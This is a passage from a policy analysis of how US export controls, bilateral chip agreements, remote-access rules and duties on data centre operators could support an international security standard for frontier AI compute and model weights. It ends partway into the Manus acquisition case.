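Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. US export controls still apply to them through the foreign direct product rule, since every advanced chip factory uses American machines. The rule covers products made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from that technology or software.

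The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has widened this reach over time. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended it further into chipmaking equipment. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the version of the rule for AI chips still applies worldwide, although the bureau has just rewritten many of the rules around it.

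American law also applies to a chip after its first sale. The buyer may need a licence to send it to another country, or even to transfer it to another company in the same one. A licence can name the people who may use the chips and set conditions for the building that houses them. An operator can lose its supply of new chips even if it has no assets in the United States and so may not fear an American court. Chips make A large in the condition K > m + qA for almost any frontier developer, including one with no customers in the states that impose the standard.

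A January rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) gives an example of such conditions. It lets the bureau consider licences for some chips below the top rank if the exporter certifies that the recipient "has demonstrated sufficient security procedures". According to the law firm Pillsbury, these include physical security for the chips and customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of the volume sold for use in the United States. The rule is meant to control who uses the chips, and a data centre could comply with it while protecting its customers' model weights poorly.

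### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) describes the rule's main parts as a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, a revised scheme for authorising data centres, and a new control on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

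The AI diffusion rule put countries into tiers. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts 18 allies that were exempt from the rule's restrictions, including Britain, Japan and France, and about 120 countries whose chip imports the rule capped. The rule barred sales to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were in the middle tier, where each country could normally import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. An agreement with Washington could double that limit.

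Operators could get around the national caps by qualifying as authorised data centre companies. A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for a single authorisation covering most of the world, but it had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in those countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside the group. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with a million chips could place at most 70,000 in the UAE. Companies from the middle tier could apply country by country, with a separate ceiling for each country.

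Authorised operators had to meet security requirements comparable to FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security programme for the cloud services it buys. They also had to report on their chips and screen their customers. The security requirements were much closer to an enforceable standard than RAND's list of measures, because auditors already knew how to test for them. But FedRAMP was designed for sensitive government data, and it is doubtful that meeting its requirements would stop the leading state-sponsored hackers that RAND's SL4 is meant to keep out.

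The control on weights covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but exempted those whose weights anyone could download. Developers based in the United States or an allied country could keep weights abroad without a licence if they met security conditions. Most other exports of weights needed a licence. The rule also treated some weights as foreign direct products, so a model trained abroad on controlled chips could be subject to American law.

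The weights control addressed one of the main weaknesses of a territorial standard, which is that a developer can keep a second, poorly protected copy of a model's weights in a lenient country. No other government has written anything as close to a binding international security standard for frontier compute. The drawback for other countries was that the US government alone wrote the rule, chose the tiers and could change them.

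### Withdrawal without a replacement

Most of the rule's duties were due to start on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce them, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. The administration said the rule would have burdened American companies and insulted friendly countries by putting them in a second tier. Industry and several allied governments had made similar complaints.

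The bureau promised a new rule but took eighteen months to issue it. In the meantime it resumed enforcing older licence requirements, which covered China, Russia, the Gulf states and some other countries, as well as companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Malaysia and Indonesia were not covered, so data centre operators there could usually buy the newest chips without a licence.

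The repeal became formal on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule removed the control on model weights and the authorisation scheme for data centres. These parts contained the old rule's security requirements. Apart from orders aimed at particular models, American export law no longer has a special control on where a developer keeps its weights.

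### Agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Two days after his administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule, President Trump announced an AI agreement with the UAE while visiting the country. It included a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that a preliminary version would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose chairman is also the country's national security adviser. The White House said that the UAE would align its security rules with America's and pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home.

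In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The department said that both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them.

The UAE got better terms in July 2026, when the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved it into a group of countries otherwise made up mostly of close allies and allowed selected recipients there to get chips without a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists those recipients.

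| Recipient | Public terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No licence needed; state-owned companies don't qualify |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed for 270 days; then they must be "U.S. companies" or apply again |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Licence needed, but the bureau "intends to favorably review" applications |
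| Other UAE companies | Licence needed unless the bureau approves them case by case |
| Humain in Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents, on unpublished conditions |

G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to become US companies, but the rule doesn't specify what that involves. They could reincorporate, move their headquarters or sell shares to Americans, and each option would give American authorities a different degree of control. Companies normally change nationality to escape a demanding regulator, but here the regulator is offering chips to attract them. A change of nationality doesn't alter the physical security or staffing of a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

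The bureau has an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to prevent American goods from being diverted. Other UAE companies can ask the bureau for approval, and it considers their "compliance capabilities and track record". National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls this process undefined. Neither government has published a security level, an inspection schedule or the results of any audit, and American law keeps information from licence applications confidential. The confidential terms may well be strict, but outsiders can't tell, including other host states that want to know what they must do to get the same treatment.

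### Whether bargaining raises the standard

The United States won concessions from G42 before supplying it with large numbers of chips. Under American pressure, G42 sold its holdings in Chinese companies and agreed to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its systems. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under an agreement backed by assurances to the American and Emirati governments. The United Arab Emirates could have bought from either side but gave up Chinese suppliers to get American chips, which is fairly strong evidence that conditions on access to chips can change a host country's behaviour.

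The UAE offered mainly military help and investment, rather than better security, in return for its new status in 2026. The July rule praises the country's export controls, but it also cites Emirati help in the American military operation against Iran and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. A host with those assets can bargain over security terms in a way that a poorer country with equally good data centres could not.

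The treatment of MGX has added to the suspicion. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that the company paid for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a business linked to the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the rule and asked for the commerce secretary to testify. None of this shows that the investment influenced the rule. If the bureau had tested MGX against a published standard, it could answer the criticism with the results.

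The agreements, which are meant to keep chips away from China, also do not protect developers from the host state's own intelligence service, one of the threats that RAND warned about. In 2021, three former American intelligence and military operatives agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle US charges over hacking they had done for the Emirati government's benefit. UAE government agencies now get chips without a licence.

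Judging by the public evidence, the bilateral terms have probably better protected chips against diversion to China, but they may have done little to protect model weights. The UAE moved from licences to exemptions in fourteen months, which suggests that a wealthy host can get terms relaxed faster than outsiders can check whether it complied with them.

### Renting what a company may not buy

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could often rent them. The bureau had long advised that a cloud provider exported nothing when it sold computing time, because the chips stayed where they were. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Southeast Asian countries rose rapidly in the ranks of AI chip importers as controls on China tightened, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers.

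The Wall Street Journal documented one such arrangement in November 2025. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for around $100 million, and its customer was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. The chips were in Indonesia, and the arrangement appeared to be lawful at the time. Chinese, Indonesian and American law each applied to part of the arrangement, but none of them clearly covered the rental.

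The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close this gap. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

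The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100 chips. Only about 300 Blackwell chips are needed to reach it, so the Indonesian data centre would have exceeded the limit more than seven times over. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The limit therefore allows a good deal of ordinary business but very little frontier training. Splitting the work between sites doesn't avoid the limit if they operate as a single pool.

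The rule also applies to chips already in use. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre's owner or operator needs a licence if the data centre later starts renting this much compute to a Chinese company. Existing providers that don't get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, face restrictions on future supplies. Exporters must collect evidence of how the data centre checks its customers, and refusing to supply that evidence counts against the data centre.

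A security standard could use the same approach. Chips don't return for inspection as ships do, but the November rule partly makes up for this by placing duties on the operator for as long as it has the chips and treating a failure to respond as a reason to stop deliveries. The bureau could ask for an audit of how the operator protects model weights, as it now asks for customer records, but it would still need consent from the operator and the host state to send its own inspectors.

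In another part of the rule, the bureau says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may restrict their exports to the United States, require new licences or lower their standing under American export law. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil already need a licence because of the risk of diversion, although American-owned data centres there are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. The penalties for tolerating evasion are the closest measure in force to the trade penalties that Trager and colleagues propose, but a host country incurs them for letting Chinese companies use its chips, not for failing to prevent the theft of model weights.

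The rule could face a legal challenge. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had itself asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power. The bureau now says that part of the ban has existed since 2023, so operators who relied on the earlier advice have good reason to be angry. According to Holland & Knight, the bureau reads its older rule as covering any data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the compute, and invites companies that broke it to report themselves.

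### What a chip's reply can prove

A licence is worth little if nobody knows where the chips went. Belfield's method, in which a server times a chip's reply to a coded request, can help with this. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 150t kilometres from the server:

d ≤ ct/2

If a server in Abu Dhabi gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. It can't be in China, whose nearest border is about 2,400 kilometres away, but it could be in Iran. To rule out the Iranian mainland, across the Gulf, the reply would have to arrive in about 1.5 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, and equipment along the way adds delay, so the server would have to be close to the data centre to get a reply that fast.

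The method can prove that a chip is nearby but not that it is far away, because a slow reply might only mean that the network is busy. It also works only if the chip alone can produce the coded answer, which depends on keeping a secret key inside the hardware.

Even a perfect measurement of a chip's location doesn't show how well the site protects model weights or who is using the chip. A chip in Malaysia replies just as quickly when the customer renting it is in Shanghai. Location checks would therefore help a security standard mainly by identifying which building to inspect and by flagging when chips that should be there stop replying.

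The chip industry has disputed whether tracking technology is ready. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the requirements, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could do it. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chip locations for US government audits. The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but it doesn't show how well the software resists tampering by operators.

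### Four bills in Congress

Several bills would give the controls a firmer legal basis. They gained momentum in November during a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for possibly diverting chips to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes four bills, and Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports the progress of three of them as of 4 December 2026.

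| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the annual defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, increase congressional oversight and restrict remote access | Cleared for the annual defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China, then extend American controls abroad | Cleared for the annual defence bill |
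| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote access | Passed the House in January 2026; not among the three bills cleared |

None of the four was law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but both chambers still had to pass this one and the president had to sign it. The administration had worked with lawmakers on the details without endorsing the measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending.

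The remote access provisions in the AI Overwatch Act may achieve much of what the stalled bill was meant to. If enacted, they would make a court less likely to strike down the November rule, because Congress would have expressly granted the power behind it. As the press describes them, however, none of the bills sets a level of protection for model weights, including the Chip Security Act, which deals with the location of chips.

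### Rival suppliers, diversion and changes of policy

Nvidia and others have long objected that strict conditions would drive buyers to Huawei, and that the United States would then lose the sale and its influence over the site. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The UAE's reported allowance alone was 500,000 better chips a year. Huawei's output has probably grown since then, but a Gulf state that wants to host frontier training would still give up a great deal by switching. The objection is stronger for a state that only wants to run finished models, because it could manage with fewer and weaker chips. The objection is also stronger against a costly security standard than against a simple ban on certain customers.

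Chip diversion is hard to measure from trade figures. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue while only about 1% of its chips were used there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. He said his government does not enforce other countries' export controls but will help American officials carry out checks. American officials had already visited Megaspeed in June 2025. According to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies later favoured blacklisting the company, but the Commerce Department did not. An inspector can count chips during a visit, and continuous location reports would show whether they stayed, but checking who used them would still require the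 customer records.

Frequent changes of policy are a more serious problem for a security standard. A host state in the middle tier of the Diffusion Rule would have had to prepare for FedRAMP-level security in early 2025. It would then have faced no general standard, and would now have to prepare for checks on Chinese customers. The agencies don't always agree either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), specifically states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, the adviser Matthias Hendrichs says that lenders hold back if a data centre's operator can't tell them when its chips will arrive.

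The core of the American controls has lasted through two administrations. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022 and still claims authority over chips made abroad. Legislation would make the newer parts of the controls harder to undo. But an operator would need years to build the isolated networks and layered defences of SL4 or SL5. It has little reason to start for the sake of American approval when the US government has not said whether it will ask for them, and when G42's approval lasts 270 days.

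## American companies' data centres in other countries

When an American company builds a data centre abroad, the host state gains authority over the building, but the United States keeps authority over the company that runs it. American companies announced several large foreign projects in 2026. The reasons on record are electricity, permits, cost and nearness to customers. None of the cases shows a company moving compute abroad to avoid a security rule, though few such rules existed.

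### Opposition to building at home

On 3 November 2026, American voters favoured restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Ballotpedia figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The measures they approved included five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria. Grove City, Ohio, will require approval for any development that uses more than 20 megawatts of electricity, a small fraction of what a frontier training site needs. Opponents worry mainly about electricity bills and water.

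Several new governors also campaigned on halting data centre construction. In *Data center diaspora*, Sunnucks cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that moratoria could delay up to 45% of planned American data centres.

A company that cannot build a data centre in one county can try another. Stanislav Kazanov of the software firm Innowise told Sunnucks that AI companies would turn to friendlier states, federal land and sites with their own power plants before they went abroad. A federal security standard would still apply to a company that moved from Ohio to another state. Kazanov expected companies to move training abroad more readily than the computing that answers American users, who would notice the delay if their requests had to cross an ocean.

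### Projects in Finland, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia

In September, Google committed €13 billion (about $15 billion) to data centres at four sites in Finland. President Trump complained on social media that Google was going there because American permits seemed too hard to get, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, attributed the investment to his country's cybersecurity, clean energy and growing AI industry, as Curto (2026) reports in *Google bets $15B on Finland as nation's president explains why*. Both presidents were describing Google's motives rather than their own, and each had a political reason for the explanation he gave.

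Journal de l'économie's *Finlande, un chantier de data center Google suspendu après l’abattage illégal* mentions the practical attractions of cheap low-carbon electricity and a cold climate, which makes servers easier to cool. The sites were also remote and seemed to have no neighbours who might object.

Google's Finnish subsidiary cleared hundreds of hectares of forest without the required environmental assessment, and the authorities stopped the work. Journal de l'économie says that work has stopped at all four sites, while Freedom Bunker's *In Massive Blow To Google, Trump Threatens “Tremendous Tax”* (2026) names only Muhos and Kajaani. Police are investigating the Muhos site, and according to ChannelNews' *Enquête pénale en cours contre Google en Finlande*, the inquiry will probably continue into 2027. The Finnish government is now considering a law that would put data centres last in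 line for electricity, which suggests that a host state can tighten its rules after a company has committed itself.

Google announced another $15 billion plan, for Malaysia, the day after the American elections. The results can't have caused it, because a project of that size takes more than a day to plan, but Google may have anticipated them.

In the documents it had to file before offering shares to the public, Anthropic said it was expanding abroad to depend less on one country. Most of its data centres are in the United States, which leaves it vulnerable to moratoria, regulatory changes and power failures, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*. "Regulatory changes" could include a security standard, but the passage is about opposition to data centres. Companies also list risks broadly in such filings, partly to protect themselves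 from lawsuits. Anthropic is still building heavily in the United States, with agreements worth about $94 billion for sites in Texas and New York.

Together AI, an American company that rents out AI compute, has made a 250-megawatt agreement with Humain, the Saudi company that the US government licensed in 2025 to buy Nvidia's chips. If Humain operates the site, the United States has less control over it than over Google's sites in Finland. The US government could give orders to Together AI and withhold chips from Humain, but Humain would be under Saudi authority.

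### Sorting the motives

American companies also build abroad to be near their customers. Outlook India's *Trump AI Data Centre Tax Threat* says they do so to reduce delays and meet local regulations. It puts India's pipeline of data centre investment at nearly $160 billion.

| Motive | What points to it in 2026 | Who gives the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Finland's low-carbon electricity; Anthropic's worry about power failures | Stubb, Anthropic, the press |
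| Permits | Bans and moratoria in American towns | Anthropic, Trump (about Google) |
| Cost | Cheap electricity and cold air in Finland | The press |
| Customers | Data centres near users in India | The press |
| Avoiding security rules | Nothing | Nobody |

The last row is weak evidence that companies would accept a strict standard. No company would advertise that it had moved to avoid one. Companies also have not had to choose between meeting a costly security standard and moving, because the United States dropped the Diffusion Rule before most of its requirements took effect.

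Finland belongs to the EU, so it would be an odd choice for a company trying to avoid regulation. Stubb's remarks suggest that a host state can also attract companies by offering better security than competing states.

Of the five motives, nearness to customers may give a security standard the most to cover, because a company that serves users from data centres in ten countries needs a working copy of the model's weights in each. A company that only trains a model abroad may need just one foreign copy.

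Host states are starting to worry that companies will play them off against one another. In December, the Finnish foreign ministry published an expert report on AI and geopolitics, which 聯合新聞網's *芬蘭搶AI籌碼 專家籲用地換研發投資、小國共組安全算力* summarises. The report recommends that Finland make companies compete for sites by promising research jobs, and that the other Nordic countries set the same conditions so that none of them undercuts Finland. It also advises against national rules stricter than the EU's. If Finland followed this advice, it would not adopt a demanding security standard alone, but it might adopt one with its neighbours.

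### Warnings that regulation will drive developers out

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might withdraw from the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. OpenAI stayed and later signed the Code of Practice. The threat may still have helped OpenAI, because legislators were negotiating the text at the time.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that governments should not give up safety rules to keep their lead in AI. He says that regulated markets attract investment because clear rules reduce uncertainty. Much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental law. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology.

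These findings may not apply to AI compute. A factory owner who must cut pollution may find a cheaper process, but guards and isolated networks mostly just add expense. A few companies could also move even though the average effect is small, and a thief needs only one badly protected copy of a frontier model.

Abiri also argues that the lead isn't worth the sacrifice because it doesn't last. By his account, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This weakens the case for deregulation, but also one argument for a security standard. If rivals can catch up within about a year without stealing anything, protecting the weights delays them less than the standard's supporters hope. The standard would still keep the models from criminals, who can't train their own.

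The American moratoria show that rules can push construction elsewhere. But a developer can meet a security standard by spending a limited sum, whereas no amount of spending would let it comply with a construction ban. In the relocation condition given earlier, a ban makes the cost of staying practically infinite. The warnings are therefore more plausible about bans than about security requirements.

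### Who operates the world's data centres

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far a government could reach abroad through companies based in its own country. It covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States and records the nationality of each operator.

The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries in 2024 and found some in 123. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. If the answer was unclear, they searched Google and trade databases. They recorded 26 facts about each project and checked the data by hand.

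Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the study uses investment as a proxy for compute. The projects are worth $360 billion in total. The results are:

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
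| Other foreign company | 12% | About 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but nearly half of the investment, because their projects are much larger. The United States also has about 54% of the world's compute capacity on its own soil, according to Synergy Research Group. Richardson and colleagues add the American-operated share of the rest:

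0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

By this estimate, the United States could claim authority over about 76% of global compute, either because it is on US territory or because its operator is American. The figure for AI data centres is about 80%. Chip controls are a separate source of authority and may reach further, because every AI project that disclosed its chips used American designs.

The calculation has a wide margin of error because it assumes that American companies run none of the projects without a known operator. If they ran all of them, the American share of foreign value would be 84% and the total would be 93%. More than half of the projects have no known operator, but many of these were still at the planning stage and may not have had one yet.

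The researchers warn that some countries deliberately underreport their computing projects and that coverage of China is especially poor. If they missed Chinese-run projects worth $180 billion, the American share of foreign value would fall from 48% to 32%, and the American share of the global total would fall to about 69%.

The search may have skewed the sample. Governments use "sovereign compute" for infrastructure they want under national control, so searching for that term could easily miss an ordinary commercial site run by Amazon or Microsoft. But the researchers began with a list of well-known operators, made up of ten American companies, twelve Chinese companies and only four from elsewhere, so they were more likely to overlook small local operators.

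Investment is a rough measure too. A dollar buys less compute where land and labour are expensive, and large buyers get discounts. Planned projects count in full, although 12% of all projects had reportedly been delayed, cancelled or seriously set back in other ways. Malaysia had the second-highest rate of setbacks, after Russia.

The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements and the latest American plans. Google's projects in Finland and Malaysia alone would add about $30 billion, or 8% of the dataset's value, to the American total. Sites run by G42 and Humain would add to the non-American total. The 48% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for 2024, but it could be quite inaccurate for late 2026.

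Even with all of these corrections, the broad finding that the United States has far more reach through operators than China does would probably hold outside China itself. But reach is only a legal ground for giving orders. Richardson and colleagues note that actual control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements.

### Operators as enforcers

A government can use this reach by imposing duties on operators, as it does with banks and airlines. Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and airlines must refuse to board certain passengers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose four similar roles for companies that provide AI compute. These companies would secure the infrastructure, keep records of its use, verify customers' identities and activities, and cut off those who break the rules.

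Operators already have much of the necessary information, because they bill customers for the computing time used. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. The operator can calculate this from its own records. Heim and colleagues think the operator could probably also tell from basic technical data whether the chips were training a model or running a finished one.

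The operator could then ask for the developer's licence or security certificate and refuse to continue without it. A security standard could work this way at foreign sites without a foreign inspector present. The operator also controls the building, so it can provide the guards and access logs.

A data centre operator can't easily see how a developer handles its model weights. Heim and colleagues say that operators cannot currently check details such as training data without access to the customer's code and data. Operators would also struggle to check whether a developer follows rules about which employees may copy the weights. Further research on confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, might let customers prove such details without revealing confidential information. Until then, an auditor would have to check the developer's practices separately.

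Many leading developers also run the data centres they use, or have close ties to the company that does. In Finland, for example, Google would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover a company's internal use of compute too. That would close the legal gap, but Google would still have a conflict of interest.

The proposal drew on President Biden's since-revoked 2023 order on AI, which called for American cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs. The chip rule of November 2026 brings back part of the customer checks.

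Heim and colleagues warn that their scheme "hinges on its multilateral adoption", because AI work could otherwise move to countries with less oversight. Customers can switch operators much faster than operators can move their data centres. Foreign governments may also avoid American cloud companies that report to Washington. Judging by the 775 projects, developers had few large non-American operators to choose from in 2024. G42 and Humain are now adding options, so strict duties that applied only to American operators would become easier to escape.

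### Opposite orders from host and home

Suppose an American company runs a data centre through a local subsidiary in Norland, the imaginary host state from earlier, and a developer keeps its model weights there. The United States orders the parent company to hand over its security records and to cut the developer off if those records show poor protection. Norland forbids operators from disclosing customer records and orders the subsidiary to keep the service running.

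The parent could obey Washington without sending anyone to Norland. If it manages the site from America, it can copy the records and lock the developer out over the network. Norland could then fine the subsidiary, arrest its managers or seize the building. If the parent obeyed Norland instead, the United States could fine it, prosecute its directors and stop its supply of chips.

A company in this position would probably obey the state that could cost it more. A parent that earns $20 billion a year in the United States would give up the Norland site if it were worth $4 billion, but a company that earned most of its money in Norland would obey Norland. American authority is therefore strongest over large American companies with small foreign operations, and weakens as those operations grow.

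A seizure could also cause the theft that the American order was meant to prevent, because Norland's officials would have the drives that hold the weights. The officials would get only the hardware if the operator had encrypted the weights, kept the keys abroad and shut the model down first. The shutdown matters because a running model's weights may be unencrypted in memory. A security standard for foreign sites should therefore specify where the keys are kept and how the operator shuts down in an emergency. Norland could respond by requiring the keys to stay in the country, which would be a good reason not to store weights there.

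The United States has fought a similar dispute over emails. In 2013 it obtained a warrant for messages that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court sided with the company in 2016. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to produce data they control wherever they store it. Under certain conditions, a provider can ask a court to cancel or change an order that conflicts with the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. Richardson and colleagues expect that claims over data centre operators would need similar negotiations.

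The precedent covers only part of a security standard. Microsoft could retrieve the Irish emails from the United States, and the operator in Norland could likewise hand over its records. But sending auditors into the data centre would still require Norland's consent.

### The threatened tax on building abroad

On 20 November 2026, President Trump said that American companies that built data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he argued China would otherwise take the data centres and said his administration would not allow a proposed project in Finland. According to *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026), he gave no details of enforcement and said he had not yet told his officials.

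Four days later the proposal still had no rate or legal basis, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump threatens ‘huge tax’ on data centers abroad*. No measure had followed by early December. Congress imposes federal taxes, and Trump's party will lose control of both chambers in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Some Democrats might like to tax technology companies, but many campaigned against building more data centres in the United States.

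In September, Finland's Prime Minister Petteri Orpo said he was "not very worried" about Trump's earlier complaints (Suopanki, 2026, *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi*).

Congress has tried to make it easier to build data centres in the United States. On 1 December the House passed an energy bill by 249 votes to 176 and sent it to Trump, who supports it, according to 世界新聞網's *資料中心自負電力成本 跨黨派法案國會過關 將送川普簽署*. The bill shortens reviews for large energy projects and makes data centres that use at least 20 megawatts pay for the extra power and infrastructure they need. It addresses two of companies' motives for building abroad, power and permits, but faster energy reviews don't by themselves lift a town's ban on data centres.

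The tax would also be hard to reconcile with Trump's own agreement with the UAE. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi includes a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Trump has not said whether companies would pay the tax there.

As he described it, the tax treats well-protected and poorly protected sites alike. Exempting sites that pass a security audit would make the tax work as an access condition and give companies a reason to pay for protection. A flat tax on building abroad would instead encourage American developers to rent from foreign operators such as Humain. The chips and weights would still be abroad, but the United States would no longer be the operator's home state.

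## Home states and their developers: the Manus sale and the Anthropic export order

In 2026 China made Meta give up Manus, an AI company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. The same year, the United States told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Neither government was enforcing a security standard, but a state that had one could use the same powers against a developer that tried to leave.

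### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. According to an article in the legal directory Chambers, engineers at the Beijing start-up Butterfly Effect developed the early version. The product came out in March 2025 under a Singapore company of the same name, and a few months later the founders moved the headquarters and core team to Singapore. They cut most of the Chinese staff and ended the service in China, according to media reports cited in *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, an article in the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times. By December the company had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

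Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus. The companies never published a price, but press reports put it at $2 billion or more. Ten days after the announcement, China's commerce ministry said it would look into whether the sale complied with Chinese law on export controls, technology trade and foreign investment (Liao 2026, *China to Look Into Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus, Ministry Says*).

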